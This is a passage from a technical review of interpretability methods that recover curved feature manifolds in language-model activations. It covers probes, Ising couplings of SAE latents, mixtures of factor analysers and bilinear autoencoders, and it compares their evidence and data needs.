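If the years lay on a semicircle, for example, two functions would be enough to recover it.

Modell set the strength of the penalties with a statistical criterion and tested every function on the held-out half of the data. The fitting stopped once further functions predicted the held-out data worse than the average of that data would. The method assumes that the year is independent of everything else in the activation. If the older works in the data were more often books, the curve would partly encode the type of work.

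For the steering experiment, Modell multiplied the curve's vectors by 100. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. Steering counted as successful if the answer was within two years of the target.

A network may also need to represent a whole function, such as an estimated value for every location in a maze or a probability for every possible state. Yocum, Allen and colleagues call this a feature field in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. Their linear field probe replaces the single vector w of an ordinary probe with a vector w(z) for each location z, and predicts the value there as w(z) · x. Modell describes the fit as a family of linear classifiers, one for each small part of the concept. Training the classifiers separately doesn't force neighbouring parts to have similar vectors, so a smooth curve of vectors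 is some evidence against overfitting, though each classifier still needs testing on new inputs.

Yocum and colleagues prove that the shape traced by w(z) determines which functions the activations can represent linearly. For example, a circle in a plane allows only a single wave, so weekday scores on such a circle can have only one peak.

### Regrouping the latents of an SAE

An SAE that has tiled a curve already contains the pieces, and the task is to find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues used the cosine similarity of dictionary vectors. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents fire on the same tokens. They recorded each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it was active and −1 if not, and fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

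p(s) ∝ exp( sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j depend on each other after controlling for the other latents. Latents that act as coordinates fire together and have positive couplings, while latents that tile a curve exclude each other and have negative ones. Bhalla and colleagues therefore treat a strong coupling of either sign as evidence that two latents belong to the same manifold.

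To see why negative couplings help, suppose that a circle is present at 10% of tokens and that eight tiles cover it, one active at a time. Each tile fires at 1.25% of tokens. Two unrelated latents with this rate would coincide at one token in 6,400, and two tiles never do. Yet the ordinary correlation between the tiles is only −0.013, barely different from zero. For two latents on their own, the coupling is

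J = ¼ log [ P(both) P(neither) / (P(only i) P(only j)) ]

This falls without limit as P(both) approaches zero, so mutually exclusive pairs stand out. However, unrelated latents can easily look mutually exclusive if they are rare. If each fires on one token in 1,000, they will fire together only once in a million tokens on average.

On the artificial data with 48 known manifolds, the couplings formed blocks that matched the manifolds, and the latents in each block reproduced their shapes. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the chance that one latent fires when another does) separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them.

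The test is small, using nine latents chosen with the help of labels. Conditional co-activation cannot link tiles that never fire together, so its success suggests that these latents overlap, as they do under dilution. The test therefore provides little evidence for the value of negative couplings.

The Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole SAE without labels. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which encodes the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues present this as a way to generate hypotheses. They call regrouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

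### Regions with their own subspaces

Shafran and colleagues need neither labels nor an SAE. They divide the activation space into regions and give each region a small flat subspace, using a statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers (MFA). An activation in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions, and z holds ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training adjusts all the regions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. For a new activation x, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it belongs to each region, and the model estimates z from the offset x − μₖ. Rotating z and the columns of Wₖ together doesn't change the model, so the individual directions have no meaning beyond the subspace they span.

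Regions can follow a curve more closely than SAE tiles can with the same number of vectors. Suppose four regions divide a circle of radius 1 into equal arcs, and each region has a centre at the average of its arc and one direction along the arc. These eight vectors give a mean squared error of about 0.008, while eight SAE tiles with one active at a time give an error of 0.050.

However, an MFA assigns the whole activation to a region, whereas an SAE adds up several features. Suppose a text mentions a weekday and a colour, and each lies on its own circle. An SAE can use eight tiles per circle, which makes 16 tiles for two circles and 24 for three. If the mixture uses four regions per circle, it may need a region for every combination, which makes 16 regions for two circles and 64 for three. The ten directions in each region can absorb a limited amount of this variation.

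Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Some regions were narrow. For example, one covered the word "National", and its directions separated sports leagues from committees. Others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. In a sample of 670 regions, a language model labelled 61% as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so a concept can still be spread over several regions that have to be joined together.

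They also tested whether the parts of the mixture could isolate a variable the model uses. In the benchmark, the experimenter intervenes on a variable, such as a city's continent or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The table gives percentage accuracy. DBM uses labels to select coordinates, and DAS uses them to learn a rotation.

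| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70 | 72 | 86 | 70 | 84 |
| Gemma, language | 56 | 59 | 64 | 58 | 70 |
| Gemma, country | 53 | 56 | 60 | 65 | 68 |
| Gemma, answer position | 78 | 65 | 80 | 82 | 92 |
| Llama, continent | 74 | 71 | 82 | 78 | 81 |
| Llama, language | 57 | 57 | 67 | 63 | 69 |
| Llama, country | 54 | 58 | 63 | 60 | 64 |
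| Llama, answer position | 74 | 66 | 71 | 75 | 92 |

The mixture beat the SAE in every comparison, but Shafran and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own training examples, which may have given it an advantage over SAEs trained on more general text. They also used labels to select the relevant parts of the mixture, as the benchmark does for SAEs.

Allowing only the centres for Gemma hardly changed the results for cities, but it reduced accuracy on answer position from 80% to 39%. Answer position is therefore encoded mainly by where an activation lies within its region.

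The steering method moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre, which also removed part of the original activation. Its median score, which combined fluency with the presence of the intended concept, was about twice that of SAE latents in Gemma. In Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8, where results were poor. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

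### Latents that respond to squares

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, keep a dictionary of latents but change what a latent can detect. In a bilinear autoencoder, a latent responds to a weighted sum of squares, such as

z = x₁² + x₂²

This has the same value everywhere on a circle, so a single latent can respond to any weekday. Projecting the activation onto the x₁, x₂ plane shows which day it is. The plane can be found from the latent's weights without running any text through the model.

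The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct all the products xᵢxⱼ of an activation's coordinates instead of the activation itself. An activation with 1,024 coordinates has about a million products, but an algebraic shortcut gives the reconstruction error without computing each one. Because x and −x have the same products, the method cannot distinguish opposite activations.

Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each latent uses one square in the atomic version, combines about 16 on average in the composite version, and has no such limit in the quadratic version. In every layer tested, reconstruction improved from atomic to composite to quadratic. This is weak evidence for manifolds, because each version includes the more restricted one as a special case and should reconstruct at least as well.

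Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents, while most quadratic latents used nearly all the dimensions available. The low dimension therefore results at least partly from the restriction. Inspection also revealed meaningful shapes. For example, one latent placed the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

When Dooms and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by only 15–50% between autoencoders, but the subspaces covered by the whole dictionaries agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. Dividing up the same manifolds in different ways would produce this pattern, but so would dividing up any other shared subspace.

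### Other changes to the autoencoder

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to its latents during training. The encoder outputs a noise level σ between 0 and 1 for each latent on each input, and the model multiplies the noisy latent by 1 − σ. This level is close to 1 for unneeded latents, so the decoder receives almost nothing from them, and close to 0 for useful latents, which pass through almost unchanged. The set of active latents can therefore vary between inputs, which is difficult to achieve in an ordinary variational autoencoder.

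Lu and colleagues trained this model on points from four curved manifolds with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions. It used 5, 5, 11 and 11 latents, whereas a TopK SAE used 10, 12, 18 and 19. The decoders in this test had several non-linear layers, unlike the SAE decoders in the previous section. On activations from a Pythia language model, where the decoder was linear, the hybrid had an error of 39.5 with an average of 22.5 active latents, while the TopK SAE had an error of 45.1 with 30.

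The matching-pursuit SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which select features one at a time, suit hierarchies. Suppose "mammal" is stored as (2, 1, 0) and "bird" as (2, 0, 1), where the shared 2 represents "animal". If an encoder takes dot products with these vectors scaled to unit length, a text about mammals scores 2.24 for "mammal" and 1.79 for "bird". A matching-pursuit encoder selects "mammal" and subtracts it, which leaves a remainder of zero, so "bird" is not selected.

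A group-sparse dictionary penalises whole groups of latents. In the earlier example, two signed latents that span the circle's plane and are penalised as one group would reconstruct every point exactly, with a penalty of 0.1. Tiling would no longer give a lower loss, since even 24 tiles had a loss of 0.106. However, researchers have to choose the group sizes in advance.

These designs reflect a point that Dooms and colleagues take from Hindupur and colleagues (2025), who argue that every encoder is built on an assumption about how concepts are arranged. An encoder designed for one geometry may therefore miss concepts that have another.

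### Comparing methods without an answer key

The reconstruction errors cannot be put on one scale. Dooms and colleagues measure the error on products of coordinates, Lu and colleagues measure it on the activations, and an MFA is trained to maximise probability. The methods also differ greatly in the amount of data they use:

| Method | Data used |
|---|---|
| Manifold probe | About 15,000 labelled works for release years |
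| Bilinear autoencoder | About 8 million tokens |
| MFA | 100 million activations |
| SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained | 500 million tokens |

A bilinear autoencoder took about 15 minutes to train on one consumer graphics card, though for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Modell's probe is quick to fit, but the steering experiment took about 100 GPU hours. Modell expects the largest models would require tens of thousands of labelled examples, unless one first reduces the dimension of the activations with PCA.

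Causal evidence is just as uneven. Interventions by Modell and by Shafran and colleagues changed models' answers as intended. Tiblias and colleagues instead added noise, which could only make answers worse. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests of their latents to future work.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the manifolds in a language model. Finding the weekdays again shows that a method can recover a known shape, but not how many others it misses. Complete lists exist only for artificial data, and the choice of data can favour one method over another. In the test by Lu and colleagues, each point lies on one manifold, which would also suit an MFA. Bhalla and colleagues sum points from four manifolds, which should be harder for a method that assigns each activation to a single region.

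Shai and colleagues trained transformers on five hidden processes at once, and the five shapes in the activations are known. Running each unsupervised method on these activations would show how many of the shapes it finds in a trained network.
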